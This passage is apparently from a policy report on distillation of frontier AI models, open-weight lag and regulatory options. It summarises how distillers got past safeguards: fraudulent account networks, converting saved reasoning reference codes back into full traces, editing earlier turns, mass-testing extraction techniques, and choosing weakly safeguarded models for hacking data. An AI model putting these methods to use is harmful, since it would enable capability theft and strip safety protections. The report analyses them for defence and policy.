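Anthropic traced the campaigns through internet addresses and other data attached to the requests. Some of this data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic did not publish the underlying data or any reply from the three companies, but other developers reported similar activity that month. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from American models and used third-party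 services to hide their access. Google described attempts to extract Gemini's capabilities and said such attacks had increased over the past year.

The later campaigns were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers seven Chinese laboratories. It attributes 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot between May and July. It attributes 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, about 80 times DeepSeek's total in the February report.

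Moonshot and DeepSeek had also forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as their own models'. One of these customers, probably linked to the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage. The campaigns therefore also gave access to Claude to people who had not passed any of Anthropic's checks.

### Limits on each account

The 16 million exchanges were spread over 24,000 accounts, an average of roughly 670 per account. Anthropic did not say how long the campaigns lasted, but over a month this would be about 22 exchanges a day, which a programmer working with an AI model can easily exceed.

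Daily averages can be calculated for some later campaigns because their dates are known. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* gives Anthropic's figures for Alibaba's spring campaign, and the other figures come from Anthropic's September report.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, forwarding customers' requests | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |
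| Xiaomi, March and April | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 | 13 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 45 | 26 |
| Alibaba at its peak | 3 million | 3,500 | 1 | 860 |

These are rounded averages, and some accounts were surely much busier than others. Even so, a daily limit low enough to stop the first three campaigns would also have stopped many ordinary customers. A limit could have caught Alibaba at its peak, but Alibaba could then have slowed down or used more accounts.

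To collect E exchanges under a limit of L per account, a distiller needs E/L accounts. If Anthropic had allowed each account only 67 exchanges in total, the three laboratories would have needed 240,000 accounts instead of 24,000. That would be a serious obstacle if each account required a different person's passport, but much less of one if a proxy service could create accounts with invented names. Limits are therefore most useful when combined with identity checks. Without those checks, the developer has to work out which accounts belong together.

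### Whether general ability transfers

Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens by February. Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert worked on, used about 20 billion tokens for a comparable stage of training. The two laboratories therefore had enough to improve their models noticeably, while DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect.

More data does not guarantee a better student, though, and Lambert notes that answers from some teachers unexpectedly make a student worse. The best models also depend on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. Another model's answers cannot replace this stage, because the student has to make the attempts itself, using its developer's computing power.

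In its own experiments, Anthropic found that distillation significantly improved coding, reasoning and tool use, with fewer exchanges than the laboratories had collected. The company's September report gives no scores, so it is unclear how close the student models came to their teachers. General ability evidently transfers to some degree, but nobody has published a good measure of how much a frontier laboratory gains.

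### Whether the blocked capability transfers

A student model can't directly copy an answer that the teacher model refuses to give. Zhipu, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, ran into this problem before it released GLM-5.3. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's researchers turned public records of software flaws into hacking puzzles and wanted a leading American model to solve them. They tried Fable first but gave up because its safeguards spoiled the results. They then switched to another American company's best model and to Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6, specifically because they thought these models had weaker safeguards. Opus 4.6 mostly graded the other model's answers.

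Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts on Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public cannot use, so limited access seems to have protected those models. Blocking gave Fable's hacking skills some protection. Neither measure stopped Zhipu from getting training material on hacking from other models. If a regulator let several models return, distillers would go to the one with the weakest safeguards, so the regulator would have to hold all of them to the same minimum standard.

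Anthropic found that distilling a frontier model can also help a student model reach dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects. This is plausible for hacking, since Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's skill to training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work, and the laboratories were collecting exchanges in those same areas. A developer can't withhold help in all of them and still sell a useful programming assistant.

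However, the finding comes from unpublished experiments by a company that would benefit commercially from stricter rules. In July, the legal scholar Bahrad Sokhansanj had suggested in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026) that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, independently study whether distillation materially improves dangerous capabilities and whether existing open-weight models already provide the same help. A regulator would need those results before deciding how much to restrict harmless answers.

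Removing a capability should protect against distillation better than blocking it. A teacher model that never learned virology cannot pass it on, even to someone who bypasses its safeguards. The student model could still learn general reasoning from the teacher and virology from another source.

### Whether the safeguards transfer

Classifiers run separately on the teacher's servers, so a student trained on the teacher's answers does not acquire them. The student would learn to refuse if those answers included enough refusals, but a distiller looking for useful training data has little reason to keep them.

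In February Anthropic considered distilled models unlikely to retain its safeguards, and by September it said that the safeguards do not transfer. Just Security also cites academic and industry research suggesting that distillation can weaken a model's safety training. Sokhansanj still considered the question open in July.

A distilled model need not be dangerous, because its developer can add safeguards. But Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says that developers have released such models without safeguards to match their capabilities. If the developer also publishes the weights, users can remove any safeguards it added.

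### How much of China's progress distillation explains

In September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It names six companies and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, and that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

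Some dates in the advisory are hard to reconcile. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, and R1 was first released in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but the advisory alone is not enough to settle the argument.

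In February, Lambert doubted that distillation was crucial to the Chinese laboratories and thought its effect would be hard to express as a number of months gained. *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation*, published by Fudan University in Shanghai in May 2026, goes further, arguing that a student model can't learn an efficient internal design from its teacher's answers and crediting DeepSeek with creating several such designs. This is a good reason to reject the claim that Chinese models are mere copies, but it doesn't show that their developers could have progressed as quickly without answers from American models.

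Sokhansanj pointed out that DeepSeek had collected far fewer exchanges than MiniMax or Moonshot, yet made some of China's most powerful models. That argument was fair in July, but the 12.1 million exchanges Anthropic later reported have weakened it. They do not prove the opposite, since some were forwarded customer requests and may never have become training data.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is a partial comparison because its founder reportedly barred researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). This suggests that abstaining slows a developer's progress, but one company's reported decision can't show by how much. In November, Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs* (2026) described a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents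 and other documents, which showed increasingly sophisticated use of American models' outputs. Chinese developers evidently find distillation worth the effort. The evidence supports the view that it helps them substantially, but not that it is the main source of their progress.

### Protecting the reasoning

Developers can make the collected answers less useful by hiding the model's reasoning traces. Lambert thinks fear of distillation is probably why Google stopped showing Gemini's traces. Claude gives users a summary of its reasoning, along with a reference code that lets Anthropic's servers find the full version if the conversation continues.

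Distillers found ways around this. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the reference codes and got Claude to turn them back into full reasoning in new conversations. Another laboratory tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting the reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory used the ones that worked in a larger campaign.

With Fable 5.1, Anthropic introduced what it calls preserved thinking. People with new API accounts can no longer edit the earlier parts of a conversation that led to the model's reasoning. Such edits had been a common way to make Claude reveal that reasoning. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, adds that Anthropic strengthened the isolation between its models.

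Hiding the reasoning also keeps it from honest users, such as a doctor who might want to see all of it when checking a suggested diagnosis. The final answers remain exposed, and a student model can still learn a good deal from a working computer program without seeing how the teacher model arrived at it.

### Finding the accounts

A single request for help with data analysis looks harmless, but tens of thousands of similar requests from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, look like someone building a training set. Anthropic searches for such patterns and for accounts with shared payment methods and timing, then tries to trace the accounts to one organisation so it can close them together. It requires the holders of some suspicious accounts to verify their identity and bans those who don't.

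The NSA, CISA and the FBI also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. This could harm an honest customer, such as a hospital whose software team is wrongly flagged and unknowingly receives worse code. A refusal would at least alert the customer to the problem. The agencies also warn that some distillers test the quality of the data they collect to detect such defences.

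Distillers also spread their requests across several companies. In April OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Sokhansanj suggests that the government give competitors clear antitrust guidance so that they can share this information without legal risk.

Closing accounts does not stop a laboratory that buys its data. Some proxy services save their users' conversations with Claude and sell them, and SenseTime used transcripts bought from such vendors. Martindale considers this harder to stop than direct campaigns (*US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, 2026). The original user may have been an ordinary programmer whose requests showed no sign of distillation.

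### The government response

On 23 April 2026 the White House issued a memorandum accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale" distillation. According to Fudan University, the White House called for the government and companies to share information and develop defences together, and for officials to explore ways to hold the distillers accountable. It also accepted that legitimate distillation is an essential part of AI development.

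The day before, a House committee had advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which proposes sanctions. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Some analysts want faster action. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* argues that detection alone will not deter laboratories that lose only a few accounts when caught. It recommends considering these laboratories for the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations, and developing minimum defences for smaller providers. Just Security's plan also begins with the Entity List and ends with freezing the laboratories' assets. The article acknowledges that Chinese companies have set up unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks of being listed, and that China could retaliate by limiting exports of critical minerals.

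By mid-October the government had not listed any company over distillation, according to Zhou. Martindale reports that China had already threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its models. Pressure increased in November, when a new chip rule arrived while American developers were cutting off access to their models' outputs, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*.

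### Evidence that the defences work

On 12 October Anthropic announced early evidence that distillers were collecting around 90% to 99% less data. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers now extracted 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, which is the same range.

This is a large improvement. It weakens but does not refute Lambert's February view that fully restricting distillation seemed almost impossible. The estimate depends on Anthropic recognising the distillers, so it could miss those who had learned to look like ordinary users. It is also weak evidence about transcripts bought from resellers.

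The earlier campaigns were so large that even a steep reduction would leave many exchanges. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges fell by 90%, about 15 million would remain, nearly as many as the three laboratories in the February report collected together. A fall of 99% would leave 1.5 million. The laboratories also still have everything they collected before the defences improved.

It will be difficult to tell how much these measures slow Chinese developers. The new chip rule took effect at almost the same time, so a slowdown in 2027 could come from either cause.

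### Theft or ordinary technique

Chinese critics mainly argue that American companies call a normal technique theft when Chinese companies use it. Fudan University's article points out that researchers at Stanford and Berkeley built well-known models from the outputs of OpenAI's models. Elon Musk testified in court that AI companies generally distil one another's models. Anthropic itself agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books it had downloaded for training.

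Just Security replies that the Chinese laboratories used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around restrictions, and that authors can sue American companies in American courts. It also argues that the government has a security interest in keeping these capabilities from the Chinese military, regardless of how the American companies obtained their own data. This reply justifies action against fraud, but it does not show that distillation itself is improper.

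Sokhansanj explains why "theft" is a poor legal description of distillation. Copyright does not protect a model's answers unless a person contributed enough to them, and an answer available to anyone with an account is unlikely to count as a trade secret. Breaking a company's terms of service is not normally a computer crime, though using false accounts to return after a ban might be. Sokhansanj acknowledged that the trade secret argument would be stronger if distillers had obtained a model's full private reasoning. He saw no evidence of this in July, but Anthropic's September report describes distillers obtaining it.

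The danger to a restricted resumption depends on what the student model can do and who can use it. An American company could distil a restricted model with permission, pay for every answer and then publish a student model that helps people write cyberattacks. This would undermine the restriction as much as distillation through fraudulent accounts. A regulator should require developers under its authority to test distilled models for the restricted capabilities before release, while leaving ordinary distillation legal. It would still need the measures against fraudulent accounts for laboratories outside its authority.

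### How much time a restriction loses

A weight leak gives someone the whole model at once, including any capability that the developer had blocked but not removed. A distiller has to collect answers for weeks or months, train a student model and do its own reinforcement learning, and may still end up with a weaker model. Few organisations can do this at the frontier. Distillation therefore usually reduces how long a restriction stays effective, rather than defeating it immediately.

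Suppose, for illustration, that a rival would need 12 months to match a restricted model's hacking skills by itself, and that distillation saves it three. Defenders then have nine months to repair software before the rival catches up. Nobody has measured the real saving, but it is probably larger for hacking, which draws on the general skills that distillers collect, than for biological knowledge that the restricted model never learned.

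Outsiders can start copying a restricted model once they can collect its answers. Offering the model to a small group of known customers before the public, as the government had OpenAI do with GPT-5.6, would delay large-scale collection and give defenders longer to prepare. Once a distilled model has the restricted capability, anyone can use it if the developer publishes the weights, but most people still can't if the developer keeps the weights closed and adds safeguards.

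## Open-weight competitors and how long a restriction lasts

A restriction on a closed model stops protecting the public once someone publishes the weights of another model with the same dangerous capability. Distillation can make this happen sooner, but competitors would eventually develop the capability through their own research. A regulator who lets a restricted model return needs to estimate how long that will take and whether defenders can do enough before then.

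### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with other tools. If A stands for the tools attackers can use today, and H(A) for the harm they are expected to do with them, the marginal risk of releasing a model M is

H(A + M) − H(A)

A should include only tools that attackers can get. In June 2026 Claude Mythos 5 was very good at hacking, but a criminal without an account gained nothing from that. An open-weight model with the same skill would have added a lot of risk, even though a closed model already had it.

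When an open-weight model catches up, A grows and the marginal risk of the restricted model falls. Anthropic used this reasoning to defend Fable 5 in June. The reasoning is sound for judging one model, but it can mislead a regulator who applies it to many in a row. Suppose ten releases raise the expected harm from 10 units to 20, one unit at a time. Each developer could truthfully say that its model added little, and a regulator who looked only at marginal risk would approve all ten, even though together they doubled the expected harm.

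### Estimates of the lag

The open-weight lag is the time between a capability appearing in the best closed model and in a model anyone can download. If a closed model first reaches a test score s on date t<sub>closed</sub>(s), and an open-weight model first reaches it on date t<sub>open</sub>(s), the lag at that score is

t<sub>open</sub>(s) − t<sub>closed</sub>(s)

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models lag closed ones, using an index of general ability from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to when the open model's weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November, 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, came out on 1 December,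 175 days behind Claude Fable 5.

The research group Epoch AI instead calculated an average, finding that open-weight models lagged closed ones by four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and measured how long it had been since the best closed model was no better, allowing for statistical uncertainty.

CAISI estimates a model's ability from the tasks it solves across several benchmarks. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, had about the same overall ability as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

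The most detailed estimate for hacking comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test from July 2026. In the first, models attempted 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, and the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. In the second, models attacked simulated computer networks, including one attack with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimated that open-weight models lag by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025.

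CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's hacking skills lagged by four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's estimate for its successor, GLM-5.3. More recently, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models in its title on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Kimi's weights came out about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June.

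| Open-weight model | Lag in general ability | Lag in hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months | 5 months |
| Amazon Ergo | 6 months | – |
| GLM-5.3 | – | 6 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 6 months | 4 to 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | 5 months or more |

Two other recent releases, DeepSeek V4.1 and France's Mistral Large 4, were at least three months behind in general ability on 3 December. Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models on Raschka's index that day, and its lag had grown to 93 days.

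None of these figures covers biology, and AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other capabilities. GLM-5.2 answered more of CAISI's sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, but CAISI was testing safeguards and did not check whether the answers were correct. AI models do have some capability in biology. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that they outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. A regulator that wanted to base a decision about biology on the lag would have to commission an estimate of it.

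### Why the estimates differ

Some of the difference comes from when the lag is measured. The lag is shortest on the day an open-weight model comes out and grows daily until the next one. Raschka's 64 days is one of these minimums, while Epoch AI's average also includes the long waits between releases.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as catching up. Epoch AI recalculated its scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results and counted an open-weight model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. Requiring a strictly higher score would have lengthened the average lag from four months to six.

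The choice of test matters even more. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Claude Mythos Preview scored 92.9% on a set of graduate-level science questions, but they scored 21.4% and 57.2% on ExploitBench, which tests hacking. An index with many easy tests will make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are.

Developers can also prepare a model for public tests. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private ones, plausibly for this reason. GLM-5.2's developer, Zhipu (Z.ai), placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on a programming test that CAISI had not published, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. AISI, however, thinks it slightly underestimated open-weight models because it did not tune its setup to get their best performance.

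A regulator needs to know how long today's best closed model will stay ahead of open-weight models, but even a perfect measurement can only show how long ago closed models had the ability that open-weight models have today. *How far behind are open models?* distinguishes between these forward-looking and backward-looking gaps. In July AISI said its results could not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview had made in April. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results suggest that they matched it soon afterwards.

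### Kimi K3 and the limits of a single ranking

An earlier Moonshot model shows that general ability can be a misleading measure of a dangerous capability. In July 2026, Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of building websites and apps. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted this result with earlier estimates that China was six to twelve months behind.

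A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 was far behind the best closed models at hacking. The best closed models ran code of their choice on the target in an average of 20 of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none. On the 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best closed models.

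The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that these results fit the allegation that Moonshot distilled Claude. That is plausible, since safeguards block many of the hacking answers a distiller would want to copy. Moonshot may also have put less work into hacking ability.

Although Kimi K3 was behind, it completed the entire network attack in one of ten attempts. The two institutes therefore concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. A regulator should measure the restricted capability in open-weight models directly, as well as how far behind they are.

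### Using the time

The main argument for restricting a capability that others will soon have is that the delay gives defenders time to prepare. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get a comparable model without safeguards.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave its restricted model, Mythos Preview, to selected defenders in April, and that GLM-5.3 followed in August with strong hacking skills of its own. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The restriction gave defenders about four months before broadly similar skills became available to anyone, though GLM-5.3 was not necessarily as good as Mythos Preview.

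Finding a flaw helps the people at risk only if the fix reaches them. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. An attacker could have used them to steal passwords from someone who opened a web page. Publishing more fixes creates more of these openings, so software makers need to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

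In October 2026, many serious flaws were disclosed in widely used software, in what some people called "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, saw this as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise, but also took reports of overworked security teams as a sign that the system was working, because more people were repairing flaws. Both readings are reasonable. A surge in disclosures could come from defenders using closed models or from attackers using open ones, so it is poor evidence of whether the restrictions bought enough time.

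### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a developer gives defenders a restricted model with a new hacking skill. A competitor would need L months to publish a model with the same skill by its own efforts, distillation saves the competitor D months, and defenders need R months to repair the vulnerable systems. The time to spare is

L − D − R

If the open-weight model lags by eight months, distillation shortens that lag by three months, and repairs take four, defenders finish one month before the model arrives (8 − 3 − 4 = 1).

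A one-month margin is thin, and it would disappear if the developer took five weeks to verify the defenders before giving them access. Stronger protection against distillation would widen it. If that protection cut the time distillation saves the competitor from three months to one, the margin would grow to three months.

Calculations that put real figures into this formula should not count distillation twice. AISI measured the lag of four to seven months while Chinese laboratories were already distilling American models, so that range includes whatever they gained from doing so. If repairs take four months, that lag leaves zero to three months to spare.

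Repairs happen gradually. Suppose that 100,000 systems have a security flaw and that their owners repair half of the remaining ones each month. About 3,100 systems would still be vulnerable if an open-weight model with the restricted capability arrived after five months, compared with 12,500 if it arrived after three. In this example, each month of delay halves the number of systems an attacker could break into, so a restriction helps even if it ends before all the repairs are finished.

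Open-weight models can catch up with a closed model during the pause. If they are five months behind and only closed-model developers stop work for six months, they will have caught up before the restricted model returns, and the restriction would then protect very little. A regulator could avoid this by including open-weight developers in the pause, or by letting trusted defenders keep using the closed model while the public cannot.

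The largest open-weight models need expensive chips, so publishing one does not immediately give everyone access to its capabilities. But the chips are cheap to rent. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated network attack with GLM-5.2 cost about $46. Smaller models also catch up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models able to run on consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within a year.

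### Why biology needs longer

A software maker can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but protecting people against a new pathogen may require developing, manufacturing and distributing vaccines and protective equipment, and improving ventilation.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the lag is eight months, that distillation shortens it by only one because the teacher model blocks nearly all biology, and that defences take 24 months. Then 8 − 1 − 24 = −17, so the capability would spread 17 months before the defences were ready. Even if distillation were blocked completely, the shortfall would be 16 months.

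Some biological defences are quicker to put in place. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and a government could require this well before it could stockpile vaccines. The actual lag might also be longer than eight months, because matching a model's knowledge of pathogens takes specialised material that general progress does not supply. Any delay has some value because nobody can misuse the capability until it is available. But a regulator could not justify the return of a model with blocked biological capabilities by arguing that defences would be ready in time. It would need either to keep the capability out of open-weight models as well, or to be confident that the capability adds little to what a dangerous group can already do.

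Evidence has been scarce for years on how much models deliberately trained on material such as virology papers would help someone develop a biological weapon. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told the US government in 2024 that no study had yet evaluated this.

### Filtering before release

Open-weight developers can apply a restriction themselves by filtering their training data. This suits open weights better than refusal training because it is much harder to undo. If every open-weight developer filtered out data on pathogens, their models could lag behind for much longer in biology than in general ability.

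Filtering training data would do much less to limit hacking ability, which grows out of ordinary programming skill. Even where filtering works, if nine laboratories do it and the tenth does not, attackers will download the tenth's model. A voluntary standard would therefore delay the spread of a capability only until one capable laboratory ignored it.

### Legal limits on publishing weights

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, considered whether the government should restrict open weights, monitor their risks or promote openness. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists possible restrictions, including a ban on wide publication, export controls, and staged release, in which a developer widens access gradually as it learns about the risks.

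NTIA thought restrictions could make biological weapons harder to develop but would also slow safety research and might drive talent and investment abroad. If other countries continued to publish weights, the risks would remain whatever the United States did. Some respondents to NTIA also argued that the US Constitution protects publishing weights as free speech, though legal scholars are divided. NTIA recommended monitoring rather than restriction at that time.

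The strongest open-weight models now come from China, so NTIA's point about other countries matters more. An American ban on publication would stop Amazon from releasing a model like Ergo but would not apply to Moonshot or Zhipu. A ban on using Chinese models would mostly affect law-abiding companies, since criminals could still download the models.

Since then, American policy has moved away from controlling weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have introduced export controls on certain model weights, but the government announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. In November 2026 it formally removed the export category for weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. A voluntary White House framework provides for cyber-risk reviews of some closed frontier models, which their developers can still switch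 off. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says the framework reportedly does not cover open models, which nobody can recall.

### International agreement

An agreement that included China could reach the developers that American law cannot. The parties could still allow open weights but agree that nobody publishes a model with a specified dangerous capability until, say, 12 months after the first closed model has it. In the hacking example, the open-weight model would then arrive after 12 months instead of five, and defenders would have eight months to spare instead of one.

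A developer cannot publish weights secretly, so breaches would be easy to detect, but they would be impossible to undo. The parties would need to test models before publication and agree on who does the testing. A government might also fear that the delay mainly protects American companies' sales. Offering that government's defenders access to the restricted closed models during the delay could make the agreement more attractive, although the June suspension showed how little Washington trusts foreign customers with them.

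No agreement can withdraw the models people have already downloaded, so attackers will still have at least the best open-weight model available when the agreement takes effect.

### Chip controls and the rule of November 2026

Governments can also try to slow the developers by limiting their supply of chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The United States uses export controls to try to keep that gap wide. Chinese companies had been able to get round these controls by renting chips in other countries' data centres.

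The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of this route with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said it aimed to stop remote computing through third countries from undermining existing restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster, an exporter now needs a licence if it knows advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

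"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of chip speed. That equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far fewer than a frontier training run needs. The limit applies to the combined total across linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing a customer's work between sites. Operators already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear they may end up elsewhere. Many American companies are exempt from this requirement. The government is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the details.

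The rule could lengthen the lag by making it harder for Chinese laboratories to train new models. It does little to limit the use of models they have already published, which people outside those countries can run on any chips they can rent. It may also encourage distillation, since a laboratory with fewer chips has more to gain from copying others' work.

While American companies go on publishing weights, the rule could at most extend the lag to Ergo's. On 3 December, Ergo was 177 days behind in general ability and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93, so if every Chinese laboratory had stopped publishing weights long before, the lag would have been about six months instead of three. That would help people repairing software, but it would be nowhere near enough for the biology example.

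The lag could also lengthen without any new policy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicted that Chinese open-weight laboratories would have funding trouble as early as late 2026, and that the effect would show in their models' progress three to nine months later.

### The case for open weights

Any limit on publishing model weights would put large benefits at risk. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers, so patient records never leave the building. It can also adapt the model to its own work, and no supplier can change or withdraw it. The suspension in June makes the value of this last advantage clear. AISI warns about the dangers of open weights but also uses them for some of its safety research.

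Open-weight models also help competition. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task, while the comparable Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Small companies and universities that cannot train a frontier model can build on a published one, and their customers do not have to depend on a few American suppliers. The software company Databricks told NTIA that prohibiting open weights would be riskier than allowing them, because fewer people would share in the economic benefits.

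Defenders use open-weight models too. The model-sharing platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, called that overstated, saying attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't.

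Papadatos's reply is convincing for hospitals but less so for software companies, which can often respond quickly. Where it holds, it supports a delay more than a permanent ban. Most benefits of open weights do not depend on the newest hacking or biological skills. A hospital that wants to summarise patient records privately would lose little if developers filtered virology out of its model, or if it had to wait a year for a model that can write exploits.

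Researchers who study how dangerous capabilities arise would lose more, because they need models that have them. So would independent security testers, who may not qualify for a closed model's trusted access programme. A delay would also give closed-model companies a year without open competition in the restricted skills, when they could raise prices. If a regulator limits publication, it should name the capabilities narrowly, give outside researchers supervised access, and let each limit expire unless tests show that publishing the model would still add substantial danger.

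## Legal powers and public oversight

Anthropic and OpenAI choose to verify customers, limit licences and keep weights closed, but no American law requires them to. If a regulator let a paused model return because of these voluntary controls, it would be relying on promises it could not enforce.

### Why a voluntary programme is not a condition

A company can change its own rules whenever it likes. Anthropic has already loosened its rules on searching for software flaws and on products built with its cyber programme. Both changes may have been sensible, but a company with this freedom could also relax a restriction because sales are falling rather than because its safeguards have improved.

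Outsiders can't check whether a company keeps to its rules. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and more than a dozen other organisations told Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers had meaningful insight into whether companies did so. They asked for mandatory, independent audits, arguing that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI, 2026).

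Rivals do not have to copy a careful company either, and one lax developer can be enough to defeat a restriction. Zhipu, for example, turned to other companies' models because Fable's safeguards got in its way. Senator Adam Schiff (2026), who wants independent monitors inside AI companies, argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that only legislation can require them of every company.

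The White House has tried to strengthen the voluntary approach through a nonbinding accord with the industry. It announced the accord on 29 September, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. According to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), on 3 December the two sides set deadlines for four of the accord's goals. Companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

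Auditors would make it easier to check what companies do. But a company could still leave the nonbinding accord, a developer that never joined would have no obligations under it, and no court could use it to make a company act on its auditor's findings.

### Whether a query is an export

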